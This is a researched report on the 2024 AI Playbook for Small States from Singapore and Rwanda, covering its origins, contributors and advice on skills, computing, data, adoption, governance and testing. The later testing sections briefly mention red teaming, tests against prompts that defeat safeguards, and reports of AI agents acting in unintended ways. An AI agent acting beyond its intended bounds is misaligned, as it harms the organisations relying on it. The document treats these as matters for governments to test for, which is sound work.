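# The AI Playbook for Small States (Singapore and Rwanda, 2024)

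## How the playbook came to be written, 1992 to September 2024

The *AI Playbook for Small States* is a guide of about 40 pages for governments of small countries on how to train people for artificial intelligence, find computing power and data, get firms and public offices to use AI, and limit its harms. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the country's digital economy, and Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation published it in September 2024. The playbook is not binding, and it has no signatories or deadlines. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*, classed it as another set of "best practices" guidelines, in line with Singapore's pro-business approach to AI.

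### The Forum of Small States

The playbook came from the Forum of Small States (FOSS), which could not have issued anything stronger because it is an informal grouping at the United Nations. Singapore has chaired it since 1992. In *Introductory Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law* (2012), Shanmugam, then Singapore's foreign minister, credited its start to the ambassador Chew Tai Soo, who worked with counterparts from countries such as Bahrain, Barbados, Cabo Verde, Djibouti, Papua New Guinea and Uruguay. *Small States*, by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names only Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde as founders.

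The forum began with 16 members. It had 105 by October 2012 and 107 by September 2019, when Singapore's prime minister gave that figure at a reception in New York (Lee, 2019, *Welcome remarks by PM Lee Hsien Loong*). Membership reached 108 soon afterwards, more than half of the UN's 193 member states, and was still 108 when the playbook appeared. Members first used the forum to back one another's candidates for UN posts, and outsiders soon saw the value of its votes. Shanmugam recalled that Ban Ki-moon spoke to the forum in 2006, when he was running for Secretary-General, and again in 2011, when he wanted a second term.

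Members pay no dues, and their only duty is to attend meetings and take part. The forum has no decision-making authority and takes no common negotiating positions. In 2023, 55 members that wanted to push a shared position in the polarised talks on the UN's Pact for the Future formed a separate Small States Group.

The founders defined small states by population and ignored land area. A country could join if it had ten million people or fewer. (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020) gives the limit as "under ten million".) Rwanda would be too large to join today. The *RPHC5 Thematic Report*, from the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda, gives a population of 13.2 million for 2022 and projects 13.8 million for 2024 and 14.4 million for 2026. Rwanda remains a member because the founders also decided that no country would be "graduated" or asked to leave once it had joined. "Small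 state" in the playbook's title therefore means a member of FOSS, whatever its present size.

### Digital FOSS

IMDA's chief executive, Lew Chuen Hong, launched a digital branch of the forum, Digital FOSS, at a 30th anniversary reception in Geneva on 24 October 2022. He explained why in his speech, *Transcript of Remarks by CE/IMDA Mr Lew Chuen Hong* (2022), arguing that the digital future had already arrived, but unevenly, and that small states were likely to be disadvantaged. Without a large home market, they find it harder to spread the cost of a new technology and to reach the critical mass of investment that research needs. Their small populations do not easily produce the large datasets that machine learning requires. The international debates that settle digital rules are also technical, so small delegations struggle to be heard.

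Lew proposed to help members build skills through workshops and study visits, and to bring them into the forums where others were writing the rules. In the speech, Lew singled out the Summit of the Future and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that had yet to be negotiated. Support for the Compact became part of the branch's stated purpose, according to IMDA's *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)*. The playbook was launched at the summit two years later.

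### What the members asked for

AI came up early in the new branch's discussions. According to the playbook's preface, the digital policy leaders who took part wanted a compilation of how policymakers elsewhere had put AI strategies into practice. Singapore, as convenor, then asked all members what held them back and what support they needed. The trade news site Human Resources Online reports that these consultations began at the start of 2024.

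In their replies, members described four kinds of problem. They were short of money and other resources. Their domestic markets were too small for economies of scale or for much influence over how AI develops internationally. They had trouble getting data, both at home and from abroad. They also lacked people with AI expertise. The two agencies concluded that officials would need to learn enough about AI to make policy on it, that small companies would adopt it unevenly, and that global talks on AI rules might not address small states' circumstances.

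None of this can have surprised the convenor, because more than a year earlier, in Geneva, Lew had named small markets, low investment, missing datasets and a weak international voice as problems. The consultation supported that view, but it is hard to judge how strongly because the preface doesn't give the questions or the number of replies.

Members also described the help they wanted, which the preface sorts under three headings:

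- **Adoption and development.** Members wanted to know how to retrain workers, how to secure computing power and data without too great a drain on energy and water, and which sectors to put first. They also wanted advice on micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs), which make up most of their industries and will probably find AI hardest to adopt.
- **Governance and safety.** Here the requests were for shared principles, frameworks and tools, and for discussion of the different ways to regulate.
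- **Effects on society.** Members worried that AI would widen the digital divide, and wanted the public to know enough about AI to protect itself from harm.

The compilers turned the queries into topics they call "focal points", each with a few paragraphs of advice, and added accounts of national practice alongside them.

### The announcement in May, and a change of title

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a panel of 39 experts formed in October 2023, held its final meeting in Singapore on 28 and 29 May 2024. *Singapore Prepares Ahead to Leverage Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future* (2024), an official release on PR Newswire, mentions a session at which officials from Digital FOSS countries described small states' difficulties to the panel. On 30 May, ministers and senior officials of Digital FOSS held a closed-door meeting during Asia Tech x Singapore, an annual technology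 conference. Eighteen member states attended, according to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. At the meeting, Singapore and Rwanda announced that they would lead work on an "AI Governance Playbook", to be ready by the end of the year.

The word "governance" fitted the plan ministers described that day. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the meeting. According to the official record, *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Digital Forum* (2024), she described a playbook on the common problems of designing, developing, evaluating and implementing AI systems securely. IMDA announced the playbook and a governance framework for generative AI in the same factsheet.

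Four months later the title no longer included "Governance", and the text covered much more than governance. Only one of its four chapters is mainly about that subject. The first two are about skills, computing, data and the use of AI in industry and government, and the last is about international cooperation. None of the official releases or press reports explains the change. The members' wishes are one plausible reason, since help with adoption comes first in the preface and takes up the most space there. But the consultation had been running for months when ministers announced the playbook under its old name, so the wider purpose may already have been there, and little except the title may have changed. In an update for June 2024 in *On the Cutting Edge* (2024), the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia was already describing the "AI Governance Playbook" as a way for small states to "harness AI positively".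 IMDA also says that it treats AI governance together with the economy and society.

### Who contributed

Besides the two lead agencies, the acknowledgements list 24 countries and two UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Ten of the countries also supplied statements, which appear at the front of the playbook.

| Region | Countries in the acknowledgements | Those with a printed statement |
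|---|---|---|
| Europe | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia, Switzerland | Estonia, Slovakia, Switzerland |
| Asia | Bhutan, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Timor-Leste | Bhutan, Timor-Leste |
| Africa | Lesotho, Libya, Mauritius, Sierra Leone, Zambia | Libya |
| Pacific | Fiji, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea | Fiji, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Costa Rica, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | Costa Rica |

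The compilers thank 24 countries, which with Singapore and Rwanda makes 26 of the forum's 108 members, or about a quarter. Europeans are the largest group, and several of them are rich countries with long-established digital agencies. One report that allAfrica carried in the week of the launch said the playbook contained input from "all the 108 Digital FOSS members". The preface does not support this. Singapore asked all members for input, but the compilers thank countries "across all the geographies" for feedback, which refers to regions and not to every member. Some governments may have replied without appearing in the acknowledgements, but no source shows that all 108 did. A place on the list does not prove that a country gave feedback or content, because the compilers thank all 24 together for feedback, content and "support for this initiative".

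The statements appear under the heading "What FOSS countries have to say about the playbook", but only those from Fiji, Timor-Leste and Switzerland mention the playbook. New Zealand's statement is a single sentence on AI's potential in the country. Bhutan's summarises its digital plans, including a language model for the national language.

Two of the other contributions disagree about what the problem is. Estonia's economics ministry says small states all lack high-performance computing and advanced research. It proposes that they work with other countries and with companies, and make whatever they build open-source and reusable across borders, so that nobody pays twice for the same software. Hamza Ammar Maatoq, an official at Libya's communications authority, focuses on the differences between small states. Maatoq writes that some are advancing quickly while others "are still feeling their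 way", for reasons of finance, experience and culture, and asks for visits and help from the countries that are ahead. Free code is most useful to governments that already employ people who can adapt it, so Estonia's proposal would do least for the countries Maatoq has in mind. Slovakia's ministry is concerned with influence, and argues that small states gain visibility by building consensus on AI rules and that compatible rules open wider markets to their companies.

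### The launch in New York

Teo presented the finished playbook at UN headquarters, during the Action Days that preceded the Summit of the Future. The occasion was "A Digital Future for All", a day of sessions that the UN technology envoy's office, ITU and UNDP had convened. Teo, by then minister for digital development and information after a change in the ministry's name, shared the panel with these speakers:

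- Felix Mutati, Zambia's minister of technology and science
- Margrethe Vestager, executive vice-president of the European Commission
- Rebeca Grynspan, head of the UN's trade and development body
- Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI
- Nnenna Nwakanma, a digital policy advocate from civil society

The broadcaster Tumi Makgabo moderated. Nobody from Rwanda was on the panel.

Its main subject was the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted at the summit. Sweden and Zambia had steered the negotiations. According to the session record in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024), Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, told the audience that the Compact aims to close digital divides, starts a global dialogue on AI governance, and encourages a global fund for AI.

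The playbook came up late, in Teo's answer to a question about working with private companies. Teo said small states hear about AI's opportunities and risks and wonder whether they will fall behind. The UN had set up its AI advisory body inclusively, which prompted Singapore to involve its own chief AI officer and invite the whole body to Singapore, where it could meet the small states. According to Teo, this process made it possible to adopt the Compact's principles and help one another, and gave Singapore and Rwanda the chance to write a playbook together.

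The consultations had begun months before the advisory body came to Singapore, and the preface traces the idea for the playbook to discussions within Digital FOSS. The text of the playbook mentions neither the advisory body nor the Compact. Teo's link to the UN process is therefore best read as a statement of common purpose, and is weak evidence of where the contents came from.

Teo spoke on the panel on Saturday 21 September, although the playbook and Singapore's transcript, *Minister Josephine Teo's comments on the A Digital Future for All panel* (2024), are both dated 22 September. The UN's draft programme, *Summit of the Future Action Days* (2024), scheduled the session to start at 14:30 on the 21st. ITU's *A Digital Future for All* (2024) and Digital Watch also give that date, and the summit proper was already opening on the 22nd. The time difference is the most likely explanation, since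 14:30 on Saturday in New York was 02:30 on Sunday in Singapore. The press statement may also have come out a day after the panel, since the news service MLex, in *Singapore, Rwanda launch AI playbook for small states* (2024), logged it at 02:53 GMT on 23 September, which was late on Sunday evening in New York. The 22nd is therefore a reasonable date for the publication.

### What Singapore and Rwanda wanted

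Singapore's interest is long-standing. At the forum's 30th anniversary, Singapore's foreign minister said the founders had to support multilateralism because they were small (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022). A country that cannot impose rules does better when many countries write them together, and better still if it convenes the meeting. Teo applied this reasoning to technology in May 2024, when The New Times quoted her hope that small states would become "a credible force in digital governance". The Singapore think tank RSIS (2025) counts the playbook among the initiatives through which Singapore presents itself as a convenor and norm-setter on AI. The playbook also put Singapore's own governance framework and testing tools in front of other governments. No official gave that as an aim, but it was probably welcome to an agency whose duties include economic development.

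Rwanda wanted international standing and economic growth. In the playbook, its ministry describes a plan to make the country a regional technology hub and cites the national AI policy's goal of global leadership in "responsible and inclusive AI". Officials at the launch put AI's potential value to Rwanda at $589 million, according to a second report on allAfrica. Paula Ingabire, the minister of ICT and innovation, had spoken in May of "enormous economic opportunities" and the particular difficulties small and developing economies face in reaching them.

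It is not clear which government approached the other. In Digital Watch's transcript of the panel, Teo credits the proposal to Rwanda, but in the version from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, she says the two countries made it together. They had other business with each other. The Rwandan delegation that came to Singapore in May 2024 also studied passport-free immigration clearance at Changi Airport and discussed with the company CrimsonLogic a Rwandan digital identity modelled on Singapore's. Rwanda's high commissioner later met IMDA to review progress on the playbook. The high commission's notice of the meeting, published by InDiplomacy as *High Commissioner Jean De Dieu Uwihanganye met with Singapore's IMDA*, presented the work as part of this wider partnership.

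## What the playbook advises on skills, computing, data and adoption

IMDA and Rwanda's ministry set out 13 focal points in the first three of the playbook's four chapters. Chapter 1 covers skills and infrastructure, and chapter 2 covers the use of AI in industry and government. Seventeen case boxes accompany the advice, each briefly describing what one country or organisation has done.

Three of the boxes are about Digital FOSS, ITU and UNDP. The other 14 cover ten countries. Singapore has three boxes, Rwanda and New Zealand have two each, and Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Malta, Mauritius, Slovakia and Switzerland have one each. Six of the ten countries are European. None is in Latin America or the Caribbean, and none is a Pacific island state unless one counts New Zealand. The UNDP box mentions projects in Uruguay, Honduras and the Caribbean in a few words each. A ministry in Fiji or Suriname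 will find few countries like its own in the boxes, perhaps because the compilers had little material from those regions.

Chapters 1 and 2 have nine focal points, and three of them have no case behind them:

| Focal point | Case boxes |
|---|---|
| Training AI specialists | Estonia |
| Training for all workers | Singapore, Rwanda |
| Computing power | Switzerland |
| Data | Denmark |
| Energy and water use | None |
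| Choosing priority sectors | Mauritius, Rwanda |
| AI in small firms | None |
| Pilots in government | Finland |
| Training for officials | None |

Members had specifically asked for help with energy use and small firms.

### Training specialists and other workers

The AI Playbook for Small States advises governments to design AI courses with local universities, so that students learn practical skills as well as theory. It also suggests retraining existing technology workers through workshops, company placements and on-the-job training. It gives the example of Estonia's AI strategy for 2024 to 2026, which included a master's programme in data science and AI, optional AI courses for postgraduate and vocational students, and more PhD scholarships.

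The box does not give a budget. Russo, Mollins and Rispal, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), report that Estonia committed at least €85 million to AI for those three years, or about €65 for each of its 1.3 million people. That money is for the use of AI across the economy, not only for courses.

A ministry copying Estonia would also need lecturers. The playbook gives no advice on finding them, or on keeping graduates who could earn more abroad. Estonia recruits from other countries, and its start-up visa has brought in more than 5,000 company founders and almost 4,500 employees since 2017. But Russo and colleagues found that its net inflow of people with AI skills fell from 5 per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2021 to 0.1 in 2024. Rwanda instead brought in a foreign university, Carnegie Mellon, which teaches master's students in Kigali under a partnership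 that dates from 2011.

By 2030, Estonia also wants 80% of people to have basic AI and data skills, and AI to be in use across all of the public sector and 75% of the private sector.

The goal for companies looks achievable. The share of enterprises using AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 14% in 2024, according to *14% of enterprises use artificial intelligence technologies* (Statistics Estonia, 2024). Statistics Estonia (2025) then reported 22%, and its *Information and communication technologies* gives 34% for 2026. At the same average growth of nearly ten points a year, the share would reach about 73% in 2030. Growth may slow, though, because most of the companies still without AI are small. In 2025, about 53% of large firms used AI, but only about a fifth of those with 10 to 49 employees did. Whether companies meet the goal also depends on what counts as "deployment", which the playbook doesn't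 define. Estonian firms use AI mostly for marketing and administration, and much less in production.

Progress on the other goals is harder to measure. In Estonia, 62.5% of people had basic digital skills in 2025, and 65% used AI in 2026. Neither figure measures AI and data skills, since people can use a chatbot without knowing much about how it works. Around 60 public authorities have adopted AI, but the percentage can't be calculated without the total number of authorities. The government has also proposed a rule that officials consider AI or automation whenever they start work on a new law, though they would not have to use it. Lehtmets reports that the rule was due to take effect on 1 May 2026.

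The AI Playbook for Small States recommends broad training for the general workforce, including people who do not use AI in their jobs. Its box on Singapore describes SkillsFuture, a national programme of lifelong learning, and the TechSkills Accelerator, which coordinates digital retraining. The Accelerator had trained and placed nearly 18,000 people in technology fields by the time the playbook appeared, and the playbook gives a total of 243,000 people "upskilled". It does not separate AI from cloud computing, 5G or cybersecurity in these figures. Because these are specialist fields, the figures are better evidence for training specialists than for training everyone.

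Singapore also draws up a plan for each industry, combining guidance on digital tools with training in the skills needed to use them. A poorer government could probably copy this more easily than a national training programme, but it would have to decide which industries to start with and who pays for workers' time.

Rwanda's government has committed to a more basic effort, using "digital ambassadors" to teach digital literacy to more than five million people, over a third of the population. The playbook does not report how many had completed the training.

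### Computing power

The AI Playbook for Small States bases its advice on compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI, on how sensitive the use is. A government can build its own data centres and keep control of them for sensitive uses, such as national security, and rent from cloud companies for other uses. The playbook describes renting as flexible and cost-effective.

The case box describes a different arrangement, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which Switzerland's foreign ministry, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, and international partners launched in January 2024. ICAIN's partners share supercomputers, data and expertise for research that serves the UN's development goals. Projects must publish their results and be open about their models and training data, so ICAIN is unsuitable for most commercial work and for the secret work that the playbook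 recommends keeping in a national data centre.

The playbook projected that ICAIN would be fully operational by early 2025. *The International Computation and AI Network*, a page by CSC, the Finnish computing centre that helped to found ICAIN, lists pilot projects that began in 2024, including weather prediction for African agriculture and a smartphone tool for detecting plant disease. ICAIN seems to have missed the early 2025 date, although the evidence is indirect. CSC's page still presents full operation by then as a plan, but CSC may not have updated it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) is better evidence, because it describes ICAIN as an initiative that "aims to create" a network.

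ICAIN was still active in 2026. The Swiss AI Initiative, a national research effort, presents it as a link to the UN and to researchers in underserved regions. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* lists someone from ICAIN among the workshop's discussion leaders. It is unclear how much computing time small states have received through the network.

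### Data and energy

On data, the AI Playbook for Small States puts quality and local relevance ahead of quantity, and suggests that governments open selected datasets to companies. It gives the example of Denmark, whose 2019 AI strategy included a free collection of Danish language resources, and which launched a catalogue of important public datasets in 2022. The box on Denmark does not mention anything that companies or researchers built with either. Denmark had the EU's highest share of businesses using AI in 2025, at 42%, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. This is weak evidence that the catalogue helped, since a rich and highly digital economy would probably do well without it.

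A ministry would still have to choose which datasets to release, remove personal information from them and pay someone to keep them current. If the country has its own language, the ministry also needs to know how the data will be used. Estonia asked volunteers to donate recordings of their speech, and Meta received a large amount of Estonian text to train its models. But Russo and colleagues found no large language models by Estonian developers (these are the systems behind chatbots). They counted 99 models tailored to Estonian, all adapted from models for other languages, and left open whether a small economy needs to build its own.

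The advice on energy is the least detailed in chapter 1. AI infrastructure can use large amounts of electricity and cooling water, so the playbook suggests working with technology providers committed to energy-efficient practices and sustainable hardware. It sets no efficiency standard and gives no way to check a provider's promises. Even an efficient data centre could strain the grid on an island with little spare generating capacity, so a ministry there would need to know how much power the centre would draw before choosing a provider.

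### Choosing priority sectors

Chapter 2 starts from the shortage of resources that members had reported. The AI Playbook for Small States advises governments to apply AI first in industries that are already national priorities. It states, without giving figures or sources, that AI has raised crop yields and reduced water use in Mauritius, and has made disease surveillance, prediction and response more accurate in Rwanda.

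The Mauritius box adds detail about the tools but not about their results. The Mauritius Cane Industry Authority uses drones to monitor cane fields and spread products on them. Images and sensor data help to identify plants under stress, and farmers use phone apps such as Mokaro to help them make decisions about sowing and irrigation. Some of the services listed, such as weather information and farming news, may not involve AI. The box gives no figures for yields, water savings or costs, so another government could not judge from it whether to buy the same drones.

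The playbook's box on Rwanda describes a service that helped call-centre nurses sort patients by urgency, in a country with about one doctor for every 10,000 patients. A chatbot guided the nurse through a series of questions and picked out critical cases from the answers. The playbook describes the service in the present tense and does not name its supplier.

The supplier was almost certainly Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health. The playbook links the service to Chatbots RESET, a framework for the responsible use of chatbots in healthcare, and to the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Rwanda. The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* describes the same pilot, and HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022) identifies the tool as Babylon's. When Babylon announced the tool's launch in Rwanda in December 2021, Babyl had more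 than 2.6 million registered patients.

Babyl had closed a year before the playbook appeared. A former employee told allAfrica that it stopped operating around 7 September 2023, less than four years into a ten-year partnership with the government. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, by Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, also dates the halt to that month and describes it as a pause for redesign. By then Babyl had reached 450 of Rwanda's 510 primary health facilities. The University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) reports that about 2.8 million people had their healthcare disrupted.

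Babylon's finances explain Babyl's closure more simply than problems within Rwanda do. The company had an operating loss of $369.8 million in 2022, and the New York Stock Exchange delisted it in mid-2023. The health ministry was already trying to protect access to digital care that August, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). Furere and colleagues conclude that problems within Rwanda contributed to the closure, including slow service, limited digital skills, lack of devices and poor integration with health centres. But they spoke to their 192 participants between October 2022 and January 2023, months before Babyl stopped, so the participants could describe the service's weaknesses but not why it would close. The participants were also largely satisfied with the consultations.

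This history would have been more useful to other ministries than the description in the box. Before signing a similar contract, a government needs to know who would keep the patient data and software if the supplier failed, and how patients would get care in the meantime. The *AI Playbook for Small States* offers no advice on this. Rwanda has since planned a new pilot of AI tools to assist nurses and clinicians in more than 50 primary healthcare facilities, according to Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics*.

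### Small firms

Micro, small and medium-sized enterprises often lack the expertise to use AI, so The AI Playbook for Small States recommends sandboxes, which are test environments where companies can try AI without the risks of a full launch. Large technology firms and the government would support the sandbox, which would offer a selection of suitable products.

The playbook could have used Estonia as the missing example. Companies there test AI in real industrial settings at a centre called AI & Robotics Estonia. Russo and colleagues report early improvements in the digital maturity of participating manufacturers, but add that the programme still needs systematic evaluation.

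Most small firms may not need a sandbox. The same researchers link the recent growth in business use of AI to ready-made tools, which require less expertise and investment. A shop that wants help with marketing can subscribe to one. Testing matters more in a factory, where a mistake can stop production. A ministry would therefore have to decide which firms the sandbox is for and who pays for it. It would also have to watch large technology firms, which have an interest in steering small companies towards their own products.

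### Pilots and training in government

The playbook advises governments to start with small pilots in services that affect people directly, such as healthcare, transport and public safety, and to learn from them before expanding. The Finnish case is about a less visible task, drafting laws. In the first half of 2024, Finland's Ministry of Transport and Communications tested a chatbot that answered drafters' questions about existing legislation. The drafters tried it while working on national rules for the EU Data Act. The Finnish Innovation Fund Sitra paid for the project, and the consulting firm Futurice carried it out. Sitra's *Generative AI pilot projects* names FinGPT and Poro among the Finnish language models used.

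The playbook says the pilot streamlined legislative work and strengthened Finland's autonomy in AI. But Kippo, in *Pilot project*, reports that the Finnish models were not yet good enough to support law drafting, because they could not retrieve enough data at once and did not converse satisfactorily. The project's report came out in August 2024 (Sitra, 2024), a month before the playbook, so the compilers may already have finished the box.

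Some of the trouble came from the government's own data. Salminen's *Generative AI to support and enhance law drafting* explains that the terms of use of Finlex, which publishes Finnish law online, barred other applications from reusing its database. The developers had to work with out-of-date legal texts, which made the tool much less reliable. A government may therefore need to follow the playbook's advice on data before its advice on pilots.

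The models, Finnish ones from early 2024, had no training in legal language and could process only a limited amount of text at a time. One remedy is to search a database for the relevant passages and give the model only those. Finland had chosen to test only domestic models for the sake of autonomy. Another ministry would have to decide whether autonomy justified using a weaker tool.

Finland's experience supports the advice to start small, even though the tool fell short. Sitra and the prime minister's office then commissioned the consultancy Hellon to study the whole drafting process and find one use for which to start building a tool.

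The playbook also recommends AI training that fits officials' jobs, so that data analysts learn machine learning and communications staff learn to sharpen government messages. Estonia trains 10% of its public employees each year (box in chapter 1), so reaching everyone once would take ten years. Its Digital State Academy also has free online courses in English, which officials elsewhere might be able to use. A ministry would still have to decide whom to train first and how often to repeat the training.

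### The advice on computing applied to a country of one million

Suppose a country of one million people has a dozen AI specialists. Its army wants to analyse intelligence, its hospitals want to search patient records, a university wants to train a language model, and several companies want chatbots for their customers. The digital ministry consults the playbook on computing power.

The companies' chatbots can run on a rented cloud, and the army's work belongs in a national data centre. The hospitals' request is harder because the playbook gives national security as its example of a sensitive use and does not mention medical records, so the ministry has to decide whether to treat them as sensitive. If it does, it needs a larger data centre of its own; otherwise, the records may go to a foreign company's servers. Much of the budget depends on this choice.

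Next the ministry has to decide how much computing capacity to build. The playbook advises only that "national needs and priorities" can guide such decisions. In 2023 the OECD published a method for estimating a country's supply of and demand for AI computing, which Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs has since used. Even with an estimate, a ministry would need price information, a power supply and staff. If its dozen specialists run the data centre, they will have less time for the hospitals and the army.

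Estonia has slightly more people but many more specialists. Russo and colleagues report that it has 12 data centres but no supercomputer and no cluster of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. It uses part of LUMI, a supercomputer shared by a Finnish-led consortium, and an Estonian cloud company handles access. As of 2024, no major cloud provider had a public computing region in the country. The government is now planning its own secure facility. Since Estonia has got this far without one, the smaller country can probably also wait to build its own, at least for everything except the army's work.

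A third option is to share a supercomputer, which the playbook mentions in its box on Switzerland but not in its advice. This could suit the university. Swissnex's *Compute Grants & Collaboration Projects with the Swiss AI Initiative* invites researchers "across Europe and beyond" to apply for time on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer. The initiative accepts applications at any time, but the university would need at least one specialist with time to write one, and it might not win a grant.

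A ministry that rents part of its computing must still choose a provider, agree where the data will be kept and make sure it can move to another company later. A small customer has little power to negotiate these terms. The playbook does not set an order for these steps. A cautious ministry might rent first, measure what its agencies use for a year, and then build only for the work it cannot safely send abroad. By then it would know better how much electricity the building would need.

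## What the playbook advises on governance, testing and cooperation

In chapter 3, IMDA and Rwanda's ministry move from how to spread AI to how to make people confident enough to use it. Their four focal points form a rough sequence in which a government maps the risks, gives companies free tools to test their systems, applies existing laws before writing new ones, and teaches the public. Two of the chapter's five case boxes are about Singapore, two about New Zealand and one about Malta. Chapter 4, on international cooperation, has four boxes and no focal points.

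### Mapping the risks

The AI Playbook for Small States divides AI's risks into two groups. Bias, toxic language and hallucination (false output stated as fact) come from the model itself, while misinformation and cyberattacks come from how people use it. A ministry needs different remedies for each group. A company can test its model for bias before release, but that test won't stop a fraudster from using the model to write convincing emails.

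To cover both groups, the compilers suggest working from a single framework. Their example is Singapore's framework for generative AI, whose nine dimensions they list in a sentence. The full document, AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), explains what each one involves. (Singapore set up the foundation to build testing tools with outside developers.)

| Dimension | Main proposals |
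|---|---|
| Accountability | Divide responsibility among developers, cloud providers and deployers by how much each controls; consider insurance for unforeseen harms |
| Data | Clarify how privacy law applies to training data; discuss copyright with all sides; build trusted local datasets |
| Trusted development and deployment | Follow common safety practices; publish "food label" facts about a model's data, tests and limits |
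| Incident reporting | Let outsiders report flaws; notify authorities of serious incidents |
| Testing and assurance | Agree on test methods; build up a pool of independent testers |
| Security | Adapt software security to AI; develop new tools, such as filters for unsafe prompts |
| Content provenance | Label AI-generated content with watermarks or secure records of its origin |
| Safety and alignment research | Speed up research on keeping models in line with human intentions; share the work between countries |
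| AI for the public good | Widen access, improve public services, retrain workers, limit energy use |

The AI Playbook for Small States says a framework like Singapore's can help governments set priorities, but that framework doesn't rank its nine dimensions. A ministry with a handful of staff can't work on all of them at once. It could set up a basic incident-reporting channel at fairly low cost, while alignment research needs specialists and computing power that many FOSS members lack.

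Singapore has since added a framework for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks over several steps, such as changing a database or making a payment. Teo announced it at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Singapore revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new framework extends the earlier work without replacing it, and AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists both frameworks along with the playbook.

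IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to limit what an agent can access before deploying it, keep people accountable for its actions, test and monitor it, and train its users. The risk depends largely on which systems the agent can change and how freely it chooses its own steps. In one case study, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, mostly simple ones such as password resets. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

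A small government could sort its own office tasks in the same way without buying anything. It would also have to check that its human approvers stay alert. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change what an agent proposes, since a very low rate may mean they approve everything without reviewing it.

### Testing AI systems

Testing is expensive and difficult for companies, so the AI Playbook for Small States recommends free, open-source toolkits and groups in which companies compare their experience. Singapore's two toolkits serve different purposes.

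AI Verify was built for older kinds of AI, which mostly make predictions from data. One part is a checklist, which the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out as 106 checks under 11 principles. A company using it supplies evidence for each check. Under transparency, for example, this might be its written policy on what it tells consumers about its AI.

The other part is software that tests models working with tables or images. As AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* explains, the tests cover three of the principles:

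- **Fairness.** The software compares error rates across groups, such as how often a model wrongly turns down men and women.
- **Explainability.** It estimates how much each piece of information, such as a person's income, contributed to a prediction.
- **Robustness.** It measures how far accuracy falls when someone alters the data, for instance by blurring the images.

Project Moonshot tests applications built on large language models. It runs benchmarks, which are sets of exam-like questions, and supports red teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a true-or-false question about nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, to check whether an application gets basic facts about Singapore right.

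The playbook describes Moonshot's benchmarks as useful "across different contexts and cultures". In January 2026, this was still largely an aim. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) recommends a benchmark for harmful content in Western settings that was already available in Moonshot, but the equivalents for Singapore and Southeast Asia were still in development. A ministry in Fiji or Zambia would have to write its own questions about local facts, laws and insults. The kit explains how, but it sets no universal pass mark, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries.

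AI Verify's software tests require the tester to load the model as a file, which is another limit for small states. A company that rents a foreign model over the internet usually doesn't have this file, so it would have to rely on the checklist and Moonshot.

Both toolkits have grown since the playbook appeared. IMDA extended AI Verify's checklist to generative AI in May 2025. The starter kit then set out tests for five risks: false output, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data and prompts designed to defeat an application's safeguards. In October 2026, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways, the government released a kit for testing agents (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The kit came with an accreditation programme for testing companies and a taskforce on cyber threats that use AI, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore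 launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*.

Accreditation could help a foreign ministry find a competent tester, but it guarantees little about any particular product. It lasts 12 months, and the foundation's assessment does not cover later changes or continuous monitoring.

An international standard may help small states more than the toolkits do. Singapore has proposed one for benchmarking and red teaming, based partly on AI Verify and the starter kit, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If large suppliers adopted it, a small government could ask them for the results instead of running the tests itself.

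### Existing law first

The playbook suggests that governments start with the laws they have, such as those on misinformation and personal data. Most of these laws are older than generative AI, but they regulate outcomes, whatever the technology. A law against disclosing patients' records, for example, applies whether a clerk or a chatbot discloses them. Governments can therefore act at once, through officials and courts that know the rules. They also avoid drafting laws for a technology that may soon change, which would take expertise that members told Singapore they lacked. The playbook adds that governments should check whether old laws are adequate, and can issue guidelines to industry on problems specific to AI.

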